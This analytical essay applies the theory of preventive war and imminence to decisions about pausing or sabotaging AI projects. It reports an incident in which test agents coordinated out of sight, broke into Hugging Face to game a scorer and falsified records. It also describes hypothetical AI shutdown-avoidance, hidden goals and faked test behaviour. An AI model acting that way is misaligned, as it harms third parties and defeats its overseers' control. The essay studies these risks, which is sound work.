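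Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. If they have about 40 years left on average, and a superintelligence that served them well could extend this to 1,400, then building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400). Like the results of Jones's model, this threshold is very sensitive to how much AI would lengthen lives. If AI extended the 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%.

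These figures compare building superintelligence now with never building it, but waiting can be better than both. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of those people, a year's delay is worthwhile for those now alive if safety research during that year lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Waiting a year to reduce the risk from 10% to 8% is therefore worthwhile, but waiting another year later on to reduce it from 2% to 1.9% is not.

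In many of the cases Bostrom models, it is best to move quickly towards the most advanced systems and then pause briefly before using them fully, at a point when researchers can study the system they are worried about. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His results leave out future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out but little if AI arrived a few years later. Counting them makes a longer delay worthwhile. His timing also depends on people still being able to stop a system when it is almost finished, which is when they are least likely to want to.

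### How long the chance to act might last

Estimates of *e*₂ for AI depend on how soon a system could escape human control. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez suggests that a point of no return could come within 12 to 18 months, though she allows that it might take longer. After that point, companies might have models that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody could switch off. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Mowshowitz thinks the danger in 2027 is substantial, but he also thinks many people have revised their forecasts too sharply. He tells readers to prepare as well for a 2029 in which life looks mostly normal.

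If such forecasts are even partly right, *e*₂ could fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in about a year. But they are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are much weaker evidence than the record of how long states take to build a bomb.

The cybersecurity entrepreneur Zack Korman is more optimistic in his debate with Liron Shapira, *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He expects security failures to do serious harm without causing extinction, which would give people many chances to learn and to stop a dangerous project. He suggests that if a company lost control of its system, the government could bomb it. Shapira replies that he cannot see anyone who could stop all the companies at once.

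AI systems have already broken out of restricted test environments and hacked companies, and people noticed. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. These cases support Korman's view of the failures so far, but they do not show that a more capable system would also fail visibly, or early enough for anyone to respond.

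Another argument for waiting is that a false alarm would discredit later warnings. A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines campaigners demanding a pause before each new GPT model while nothing terrible happens. The commenter expects that nobody would take the idea seriously by the time a dangerous model arrived, and would therefore wait for a significant chance of imminent danger. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* predicts the opposite, that pausing once would make people more likely to pause again. The hurricane and tornado studies suggest that either could happen.

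Mowshowitz expects critics to treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the forecasters were wrong. That would be a mistake if the forecasters had given disaster only a modest probability. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 20% and another at 1%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If no disaster happens, the observer's confidence in the first forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 45%.

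*AI pause: the case for ASAP* points out that nobody can stop AI development the moment they decide to. Governments would first need laws, inspectors and a way to find the relevant computers, all of which they could prepare while they waited. In the example at the start, suppose a later strike would avert only half the harm (*e*₂ = 0.5), so that waiting brings a loss of 12. If preparations added a loss of 1 but raised *e*₂ to 0.8, the total loss from waiting would be 7, which is less than the loss from striking now. Anyone who wants to wait for better evidence about AI therefore has good reason to support the monitoring and shutdown powers that would make a later response work.

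### Imminence in law

States have rarely been willing to let one another make this calculation case by case. The traditional legal limit comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837, British forces crossed the border at night, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. Britain called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, answered that Britain would have to show a need to act that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", with no time to deliberate. It would also have to show that it had used no more force than the need required.

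The judges at Nuremberg applied this test. German defendants argued that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. Britain and France had made such plans, but the tribunal rejected the defence because it found that no landing was imminent when Germany attacked.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 prohibits the use of force against other states but preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may act in self-defence before it is attacked. Many accept this when an attack is imminent, but few do when the threat is still developing.

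The US National Security Strategy of September 2002, published six months before the invasion of Iraq, tried to loosen the rule of imminence. It observed that lawyers had usually looked for visible preparations for an attack, such as the movement of armies and navies, but that terrorists and hostile states could now use easily hidden weapons. It concluded that the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" and might act even if it did not know when or where an attack would come. It also warned other nations against using pre-emption as a pretext for aggression.

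Hidden weapons are a problem for the traditional test, but the strategy offered no clear limit in its place. In *Self-Defense Against an Imminent or Actual Armed Attack by Nonstate Actors* (2012), Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more precise test for attacks by armed groups. On his account, whether an attack is imminent depends on how soon and how likely it is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender is likely to have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. This last factor is close to *e*₂. If the present chance is the last good one, a state need not wait until the attack is hours away. But officials who want to act can nearly always convince themselves that this is their last chance.

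### The moral case for a strict rule

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thinks Webster's test is too strict and the doctrine of preventive war too permissive. He would allow a first strike against a "sufficient threat", which requires that the enemy has shown an intention to do injury, that it is making active preparations that turn the intention into a positive danger, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk. He judges that Israel faced such a threat in June 1967. A state that is merely growing stronger does not pose one, however much its neighbours fear the result.

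An AI that had shown no clear hostility would also fail Walzer's test, which requires a manifest intention to harm. But Walzer was writing about war and wanted strong reasons before states began killing people, so pausing a training run does not need as strong a justification.

In *Preventive War*, David Luban (2004) asks what would happen if every state had the right to preventive war that one state claims. Many states have rivals that might one day threaten them. If each could attack on that ground, wars would become more common, and each side's right to attack would give the other more reason to fear it. Governments would also judge their own cases, with incomplete evidence and strong motives to see danger. Luban accepts a narrow exception for a state threatened by an aggressive regime that has a violent record and is building up its means of attack. Even this exception would have been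 tempting to misuse in 2003, since Iraq under Saddam Hussein fitted much of the description.

Jeff McMahan objects to preventive war because of the people it would kill. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), he argues that people become liable to defensive harm when they are responsible for a wrongful threat. Before a state has decided to attack, most of its soldiers have done nothing to create such a threat. Killing them for what their leaders might order later is therefore much harder to justify than killing soldiers who are taking part in an unjust attack. McMahan allows that preventive war might sometimes be justified as the lesser evil, but only if it averts far more harm than it does to people who are not liable.

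His objection applies fully to bombing a rival's data centre, where the technicians and guards may have no part in any threat. It hardly applies to a developer that stops training its own model. The people harmed by that decision have done no wrong either, but they lose only a service or an income, and societies routinely impose such losses for safety when they recall a car or suspend a medicine.

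### When imminence comes too late

A rule of imminence is useful mainly because actors misjudge threats in ways that suit them. Suppose a strike is justified only when the probability of an attack is above 10%. The evidence supports 5%, but frightened officials put it at 20%, so they will strike by mistake if they follow their own estimate. A rule that makes them wait until an attack is imminent requires evidence that is harder to imagine or invent, such as troops moving to the border. Even this evidence can mislead, since a country that fears an attack also mobilises, but it is far better than the evidence of Iraqi weapons in 2002.

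The rule of imminence protects against actors who are too ready to strike. A developer deciding whether to curb its own profitable AI is more likely to wait too long, since most of the harm would fall on other people, and requiring it to wait for imminent danger would reinforce that bias. The case for a strict rule is stronger when a government is considering an attack on a foreign AI project, because Luban's concerns apply there much as they do to any other preventive strike.

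The rule of imminence also works only if danger becomes visible while people can still stop it. An army takes days or weeks to mobilise, and the other side can usually see it and respond. A nuclear programme is harder to stop in time, because once a state has a bomb it can threaten anyone who tries to take it away. Suppose an AI will give its first clear sign of hostility in ten months, and people can stop it only within the next twelve. If a shutdown takes three months to organise, anyone who waits for that sign will be too late. A hostile AI that understood its situation might give no sign until people could no longer stop it.

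Someone who accepts this argument needs a substitute for imminence, or any powerful AI could become a target on suspicion alone. The strike threshold already requires stronger evidence for more harmful measures. Bethlehem's last factor would also count, so the case for acting now would be stronger if later measures were likely to fail and weaker if preparation could keep them effective.

### Accountability before and after a strike

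Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004) propose a different safeguard in *The Preventive Use of Force*. They think a complete ban on preventive force may leave people exposed to massive human rights violations, while letting each state decide for itself invites abuse and error. They would therefore allow states to act preventively only within institutions that hold them to account before and after the strike.

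A state that wanted to strike would first have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council and accept a later review by an impartial body. If the reviewers found that the state had misrepresented the danger or used excessive force, it would face penalties such as having to compensate the victims. States that had opposed the strike would also be accountable, and could have to share the cost of dealing with the threat if it proved real. If the Council failed to act, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies under similar conditions.

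Under this arrangement, a striker that had to compensate foreigners could no longer ignore their losses, so its threshold in the earlier example would rise from 8% back to 20%. States that would otherwise oppose action casually would also have a reason to examine the evidence.

Past strikes give little reason to expect powerful states to cooperate. After al-Shifa, the United States opposed an inspection and would not release its soil sample. The inquiries into Iraq were thorough, but they came after the war, and nobody compensated the Iraqis for the error. Reviewers may also be unable to establish what would have happened without a strike, as the long dispute over Osirak shows. They could still judge whether officials described their evidence honestly, because that does not depend on how events turned out.

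For AI, the review before action matters more. If a developer withdrew a model by mistake, it could compensate its customers, and outside experts could examine the model afterwards to see whether the fear was justified. If it mistakenly kept a hostile model running, there might be nobody left to hold it to account. Buchanan and Keohane's idea would require developers to justify keeping a model running, as well as withdrawing it, to people who have no share in their revenue. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let independent evaluators see their work and test their models. Those evaluators can improve the evidence, but the companies still decide how to act on it unless a law or binding agreement gives that power to someone else.

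## How a target behaves when it expects a strike

The probability that a threat is real depends partly on what the target expects the other side to do, because a government that fears an attack may abandon a weapons programme, hide it or hurry to finish it. The calculations so far have left this out by treating the probability as fixed. Debs and Monteiro (2014) modelled this interaction in *Known Unknowns* and used the model to explain the invasion of Iraq.

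### A hidden decision to arm

Fearon and Powell took the coming shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts happen because a state decides to build up its military. Kocher illustrates this with Japan and Germany, whose economies grew quickly relative to America's in the 1980s. The United States never saw them as a military threat, because neither chose to build powerful forces or nuclear weapons. Iran has not gained on the United States economically, but a decision to build a bomb would transform its position.

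Such a decision takes years to produce results, which gives a stronger state time to strike first. If that state could see every investment, the target would expect an attack before its weapons were ready and would have no reason to start arming. Kocher concludes that the commitment problem never causes war when the rising state's power comes from visible investments. For war to break out, the target must have some chance of arming in secret.

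In the two-period version of the model, the target first decides whether to arm, at a cost of *k*. If it arms, its rival finds proof with probability *p*ₛ. A rival that finds no proof sees the same ambiguous signal whether or not the target has armed. The rival then chooses between peace and a preventive war, which costs it *c* and removes any new weapons. If it chooses peace and the target has armed, the target gains *D* at the rival's expense in the second period.

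Arming can pay off only if the rival finds no proof, so the expected gain is at most (1 − *p*ₛ)*D*. Peace holds if that gain does not exceed the cost of arming:

(1 − *p*ₛ)*D* ≤ *k*.

The target then does not arm, and the rival has no reason to attack.

Suppose the condition fails, and *D* is greater than both *k* and *c*. Neither side can now afford to be predictable. If the target never armed, the rival would never attack, and arming would become profitable. If the target always armed, the rival would always attack, and the target would waste its money. Each side therefore has to leave the other guessing. The target arms with probability

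1 / (*p*ₛ + (1 − *p*ₛ)*D*/*c*).

The rival always attacks when it has proof. After an ambiguous signal, it keeps the peace with probability

*k* / ((1 − *p*ₛ)*D*).

If *D* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1, *k* = 0.05 and *p*ₛ = 0.5, the expected gain from arming can be as high as 0.25, five times its cost, so peace cannot be certain. The target arms one time in three, and the rival attacks after 80% of ambiguous signals.

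In 300 such encounters, the target arms 100 times. The rival finds proof in 50 of these cases and attacks. The other 250 encounters produce an ambiguous signal, and in 200 of them the target has not armed. The rival attacks in 80% of the ambiguous cases, hitting 160 unarmed targets and 40 armed ones. Together with the 50 attacks based on proof, that makes 250 wars, of which 160, or 64%, are mistaken.

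After an ambiguous signal, the chance that the target has armed is 50 in 250, or 20%. This is exactly the rival's threshold for striking, since a war would bring a loss of 0.1 but prevent a loss of 0.5 if the target has armed. The target's own choices keep the probability at this threshold, because the rival would always attack if the target armed more often and never attack if it armed less often.

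Changing only the chance of finding proof gives these results:

| Chance of finding proof | Target arms | Rival attacks on an ambiguous signal | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 80% | 83% | 64% |
| 80% | 56% | 50% | 72% | 31% |
| 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection steadily reduces the number of mistaken wars, but at first it makes the target arm more often. As detection improves, a rival that finds no proof of arming is more reassured, so it attacks less often and the target is more willing to risk arming. Once the rival would find proof at least 90% of the time, the target no longer gains by arming and the danger of war disappears. A moderate improvement in inspections may therefore look like a failure because more states cheat, even though a further improvement would stop them.

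The rival's expected loss is 0.1 in each of the first three rows, the same as the loss from a war, and zero in the last. The rival should therefore be willing to give up almost as much for inspections that reach the 90% mark as it would lose in a war.

### Why more effective wars are more often mistaken

Debs and Monteiro also analyse a longer game, in which the target can try to arm again. In this game, a war is more effective the longer it keeps the target disarmed. They find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming.

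A rival has reason to start a war on weaker evidence if the war would bring twenty years of safety rather than two. The target knows this and arms less often. The rival still has to attack on some ambiguous signals, because otherwise the target would start arming again. Since the target now arms less often, more of these attacks hit a target that has not armed.

Lower losses from war (*c*) have a similar effect in the two-period game. If *c* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the example, the target arms only 18% of the time, but the rival still attacks after 80% of ambiguous signals. The share of wars that are mistaken rises from 64% to 80%. If *c* falls to 0.01, the target arms 4% of the time and 96% of wars are mistaken.

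A long record of mistaken strikes could therefore mean that the threat of attack is deterring real programmes, or that officials are bad at judging evidence. We can't tell which from the number of mistakes alone. The model also assumes that war disarms the target, at least for a while. It leaves out that an attack might make the target more determined to arm, as Israel's raid on Osirak may have done.

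### Iraq and David Lake's objections

Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States could not tell whether Iraq had an active weapons programme and feared that Saddam Hussein would one day reveal a finished weapon. Saddam could not easily prove that he had no programme. War against a much weaker state also seemed likely to do the United States little harm and to remove the danger for good, so ambiguous evidence was enough for it to invade. On their account, rational leaders could have made the mistake of invading.

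The political scientist David Lake, whose explanation of the war they had criticised, replied on the blog Duck of Minerva. He welcomed the model but thought it left out much of what had happened.

Lake first objects that Saddam hardly tried to show that he had disarmed. For years Saddam obscured his intentions and actions, which Lake attributes to his wanting to deter Iran and Iraq's Shia majority. The model has only one audience, so it can't represent this motive. Braut-Hegghammer's research casts doubt on the idea that Saddam was bluffing, but she too finds that the regime helped create the ambiguity. In the model, the ambiguity is only a limit on what the rival can observe.

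Lake also questions whether there was any uncertainty in 2002, writing that everyone in the Bush administration was "absolutely convinced" that Iraq was developing such weapons. This is a serious problem for the model, in which the rival's beliefs are right on average. In the example, a rival that saw an ambiguous signal would put the chance of arming at 20%, and the target would be arming in one case out of five. A rival that was always convinced would always attack. A target that understood this would gain nothing by arming, so every war would be mistaken. That is closer to what happened in 2003, but the wars would then result from the rival's mistaken beliefs, which the model does not explain. An always-convinced rival also doesn't explain why Saddam did not give in fully when war was almost certain, a puzzle Lake himself raises.

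Lake's last objection is that the administration judged the war's effectiveness by whether it would remove Saddam and ignored the anarchy that might follow. He suspects that this was deliberate, because a realistic estimate of the war's costs would have lost public support. Elizabeth Saunders, who has written a book on how presidents approach military intervention, offered a different explanation in the comments. She argues that some leaders believe a threat comes from a state's institutions, so they count the cost of rebuilding the state. Bush disdained nation-building and left that cost out. She thinks Al Gore might have included it and stayed out of Iraq.

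Misjudging the cost of a war can matter more than misjudging the evidence. Suppose officials think a war will cost 0.1 when it will really cost 0.4. They will attack once the chance of a real threat reaches 20%, when they should wait until it reaches 80%. Lake's account fits the beliefs and costs in the Iraq war better than Debs and Monteiro's does. But Debs and Monteiro show that even careful officials could still have started mistaken wars, as long as Iraq could have armed in secret.

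### Sabotage between states over AI

Building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, also takes time and money before it changes the balance of power, so rivals have a chance to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would take that chance, because a state racing to build superintelligence could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and might then dominate every other state. They expect any aggressive bid for dominance to provoke sabotage, and their MAIM scheme relies on that prospect to deter such bids.

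They describe a series of escalating measures. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project, then might secretly corrupt its training data or damage its chips. Open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems would come next, followed by missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. They consider defence impractical because building a large data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies could still get in.

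In Debs and Monteiro's terms, Hendrycks and colleagues assume that *p*ₛ is high and *c* is low. If *p*ₛ is high enough, nobody bids for dominance, so nobody needs to carry out the threat of sabotage. If it falls short, the low cost of sabotage becomes a danger, because it encourages attacks on ambiguous evidence, which mostly hit projects that were not bids for dominance. That might be tolerable if the only result is a spoiled training run, but it would be much worse if the victim retaliated.

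They also note that training runs are unpredictable, so a failure caused by sabotage could look like an ordinary fault. This makes sabotage safer for the attacker but weakens deterrence, because a state that blames its own engineers will try again.

AI also makes deterrence harder because the chips that train a dangerous system can run profitable services, whereas a weapons programme is mostly an expense. The net cost of "arming" may therefore be very small. If *k* in the example fell from 0.05 to 0.005, the chance of finding proof would have to reach 99% instead of 90% to keep the peace. A rival could restore some deterrence by threatening the profitable services as well, but that would also threaten the ordinary people who rely on them.

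Deterrence also requires both sides to know what would provoke an attack. Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that a red line must correspond to something the other side wants to prevent, that both sides must know where it is, and that each must be able to see when the other crosses it. One possible red line is training a model that reaches some advanced level of hacking ability. But a state may not know how capable its own model will be until training is over, and its rival would know even less. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the remaining hard problems.

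A government may cross an unclear red line without meaning to, or may build right up to it because it believes nobody will act. A clearer line, such as a limit on the number of chips in one place, would be easier to monitor, but it would also catch many harmless projects and miss dangerous ones that needed fewer chips.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour an international halt to advanced AI, add several practical doubts. Rivals must be able to detect and stop a project faster than it can advance in secret. That may be possible while progress depends on huge training runs, but it would be much harder if developers needed only a little extra training on an existing model. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep models away from terrorists but weak enough for foreign spies to see what was happening. And each act of sabotage may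 reveal a weakness that the victim then fixes, leaving fewer methods for the next attempt.

It is also doubtful that states would go as far as war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, going to war over activity that looks harmless. They note that both countries have nuclear weapons and that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think either country might become more willing to fight if its rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, more likely to turn into a war.

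These doubts weaken the claim that sabotage already keeps the peace. The states involved could still strengthen their position by opening their projects to inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend this, partly so that rivals can spare data centres that only serve consumers. In the model, good enough inspection eliminates both arming and mistaken war.

### How a leading state could show restraint

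A state that expects to lead in AI could also try to reassure its rivals about how it would use that lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. This is Fearon's commitment problem, with the United States as the rising state.

Even a large sacrifice made as a gesture of goodwill would not show rivals whether the American government is restrained or aggressive. Suppose that war now would do the United States 20 units of harm, and that an aggressive government would value dominating its rivals at 100 units, while a restrained one would gain nothing from it. To avoid the war, the restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 units. The aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120, because it would also gain the chance to dominate later. The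 government that rivals should fear would therefore have more reason to make the gesture.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, because it falls only on a government that breaks it. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 100 to restrain the aggressive government. Loss of reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to impose their own punishment. Rivals might also trust today's president but fear the next one, or fear that great power would change the intentions of anyone who had it.

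Patell and Guest consider several ways to make the penalty larger or the promise harder to break. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or train its AI systems to refuse requests that would violate another country's sovereignty. Each idea has large gaps. A state with overwhelming power might take its chips back by force, an enemy might find a way to keep the defensive weapons locked during an attack, and nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that the United States had no secret system without these limits.

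More ordinary measures include diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint and giving Congress more control over the use of force. These would not reassure a rival certain of being dominated, but real rivals are likely to be less certain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could give any state such dominance, a 50% chance that, if so, the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that it would then abuse its position. The combined risk is 12.5%. If the rival's strike threshold is 10%, lowering only the chance of abuse to 35% would cut the risk to about 8.8% and remove the reason to attack.

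This is the most persuasive part of their case. Modest reassurance can prevent a war when the rival is close to its threshold for attacking, even though no available measure would make the promise fully credible. Some measures could still backfire. For example, rivals might take new rules for secret AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

### When both sides fear a first strike

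Debs and Monteiro's target can arm, but it cannot strike first. When either side can strike first, fear alone may cause a war that both would rather avoid. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

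Suppose each side gets 6 from lasting peace, 5 from attacking an opponent that does not attack, 1 if both attack, and 0 if it holds back and the other attacks. Peace is the best result for both, but a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack does better by attacking. As one side becomes more afraid, it becomes more likely to attack, which gives the other side more reason to fear it, so a small suspicion can grow into a war.

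The remedies for Schelling's problem are reassurance and making a first strike less useful. If the payoff for attacking an unprepared opponent were only 2 instead of 5, each side would hold back until it thought the other was at least 80% likely to attack. States have tried to make a first strike less useful by putting nuclear missiles on submarines, which an enemy cannot easily destroy in a surprise attack.

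Rendall and colleagues think people and an advanced AI could each have a reason to strike first, even if both preferred to cooperate. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down before it could.

### An AI that expects a shutdown

An AI could resist being turned off even if it did not value its own life, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system pursuing it keeps running. If such a system expected its developers to shut it down as soon as they noticed its goals, it would have a reason to hide those goals. If it also expected the developers to discover them soon, it would have a reason to act quickly. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a superintelligent system could spread copies of itself over the internet, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running.

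In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein give a more pessimistic account than Schelling's. They consider AI systems that have broadly human abilities but goals that people do not share. In their model, each side does better by destroying or permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does. The same is true in the example above if the value of peace is changed from 6 to 3. Attacking then brings 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. Reassurance would not help, because even a side that felt completely safe would attack.

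They propose to make peace worth more by giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People and AI systems could then trade, and both would lose the benefits of future trade if they fought. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little alone, because it would give neither side much to gain from the other's survival. Their argument is based on human safety, whether or not AI systems can suffer.

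If trade added 10 to the value of peace, each side would get 13 from peace and only 5 from a successful attack. Each would then hold back unless it thought the other was more than about 89% likely to attack. Rights would therefore turn Salib and Goldstein's problem into a mild version of Schelling's, in which some fear of a first strike would remain but it would take far more suspicion to start a fight.

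The proposal depends on people having something an AI would want to buy. Even a party that is better at everything can gain from trade by concentrating on what it does best. But an AI that could replace human workers with cheap machines might gain more from taking the land and energy people use than from buying anything they could sell. If trade added only 1 to the value of peace, attacking would again be the better choice. The argument is therefore strongest for systems roughly as capable as people and weakest for the superintelligent systems that cause the most concern.

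The commitment problem arises here too. A growing AI might respect its contracts while it was weak and abandon them once it could win. People might also break their side of the bargain, since a legislature can repeal a right and a developer can retrain a system until it no longer wants what it bargained for. An AI that knew this might put little trust in the law.

Rights could also make a hostile system harder to stop. An AI with its own money could rent computers, hire people and pay lawyers to contest a shutdown. The developer would lose some of the control that makes it safe to wait and see whether the system is dangerous. Property rights would therefore be a risky first step for a system whose intentions are unknown.

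Developers can offer smaller reassurances at less risk. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights makes a shutdown less final, because the developer could run the model again later. Storing them costs little and gives the system no new power. The promise would help only with an AI that knew about it, believed it and cared about its own survival, so it would not satisfy one that needed to keep running now to achieve some other goal.

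### Aims that nobody chose

Debs and Monteiro's model fits an AI best when the danger is something the system does in secret, such as copying its weights to an outside computer or leaving itself a way back into a network. Like a secret weapons programme, these are hidden actions with a delayed benefit. If monitoring were good enough, a system that weighed the consequences would have no reason to try them.

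In the model, the prospect of detection stops the target from arming, but it cannot stop an AI system from having a hidden goal that training has already given it. Training rewards a system for what it does, while the reasons behind its behaviour remain largely unknown, and Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals could produce the same behaviour. A system could therefore end up with a dangerous goal that neither it nor its developers chose.

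Suppose one in three AI systems has hostile aims, the same proportion as the targets that arm in the first example, and that tests detect hostile aims 95% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Detection that good would deter every state from arming, but one in three AI systems would still be hostile. About 2.4% of the systems that passed the tests would be hostile. Better tests would protect people by identifying dangerous systems to curb, but they wouldn't make such systems less common.

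Pressure could still change how hostile systems behave. A hostile system that understood its situation might imitate a harmless one during tests. Developers could also accidentally teach a system to hide misbehaviour if they retrained it whenever they caught it misbehaving, since this would reward both good behaviour and misbehaviour they failed to notice. In both cases, the chance of detection would be lower than earlier tests had suggested.

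The model also assumes that the target knows what it has done and why. Unlike Iraq's leaders, an AI may be unable to report its own aims accurately, so even an honest denial would be weak evidence that it was harmless.

Developers can copy an AI system, put the copies in different situations, examine their internal workings and retrain them, which no state can do to its rival. While its developers still control it, an AI with hidden aims is therefore less like an armed state than the model implies. If it escaped that control and began to choose its actions with their response in mind, it would be much more like one.

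## What would count as evidence that an AI is hostile

Developers have to infer an AI system's aims from its behavior and whatever they can observe of its reasoning. One unusually detailed case is from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. (An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line.) Investigators have published a long account of what these agents did and wrote, but people still disagree about whether it shows hostility.

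### Harmful ability, disobedience and hostile aims

An AI is hostile if it aims to gain power or escape human control, not merely if it can do great harm or breaks its instructions. Of the three, the aim is the hardest to establish.

Evidence of ability shows how much harm a system could do if it tried. A specialist told Scientific American that the agents in the July case stood out for exploiting several weaknesses together and continuing into a live system, though they did not invent a wholly new kind of hacking. A system that did only what its users asked could have the same skill, so skill alone does not show hostility.

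AI models often disobey, for many reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, could not confidently assess the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model tried to cheat so often. A model may break a rule because it misread the rule, because its training rewarded shortcuts, or because it has a goal its developers would reject.

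How much disobedience should raise suspicion depends on how often harmless systems disobey. Suppose 5% of systems are hostile, and 60% of hostile systems and 40% of harmless ones break the rules of a hard test. By Bayes's rule, a system that breaks the rules has only a 7% chance of being hostile. If 30% of hostile systems but only 2% of harmless ones hide what they did from the people in charge, a system that does so has a 44% chance of being hostile. Hiding the behavior is much stronger evidence of hostility than cheating, at least if harmless systems rarely have a reason to hide it.

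A disobedient system can be worth curbing even if it isn't hostile, because a break-in does the same damage whatever the motive. But the motive affects what developers should expect after they fix the test or the training. A system that isn't hostile will probably stop cheating, while a hostile one may only become more careful to avoid detection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to use one particular flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

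Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They trace the main events to 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 had taken part, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

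About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to agents that were using an internal system as a message board, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents used that system so heavily that it went down. OpenAI investigated, repaired the weakness it had found and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the agents set up the new board.

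### What the agents were trying to do

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way to work out the flag for any task. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the flag and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

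The investigators used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined when the attack was growing fastest. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60, and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions online. Both motives were present, but Wijk and colleagues better explain why agents that already had the answers kept going.

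Many of the agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning that the user had authorised access only to the target server, not to Hugging Face. Another considered the attack outside its task but continued because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. A few held back. One refused to take part after deciding the activity was malicious, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access because it saw this as manipulation. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone.

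About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. These were small, obvious attempts, and the agents' reasoning behind them concerned the automated scorer. Attempts to deceive people were rarer and weaker. For example, some agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions when sending them to Hugging Face. The investigators could not rule out better-hidden deception, since successful tampering might leave no trace.

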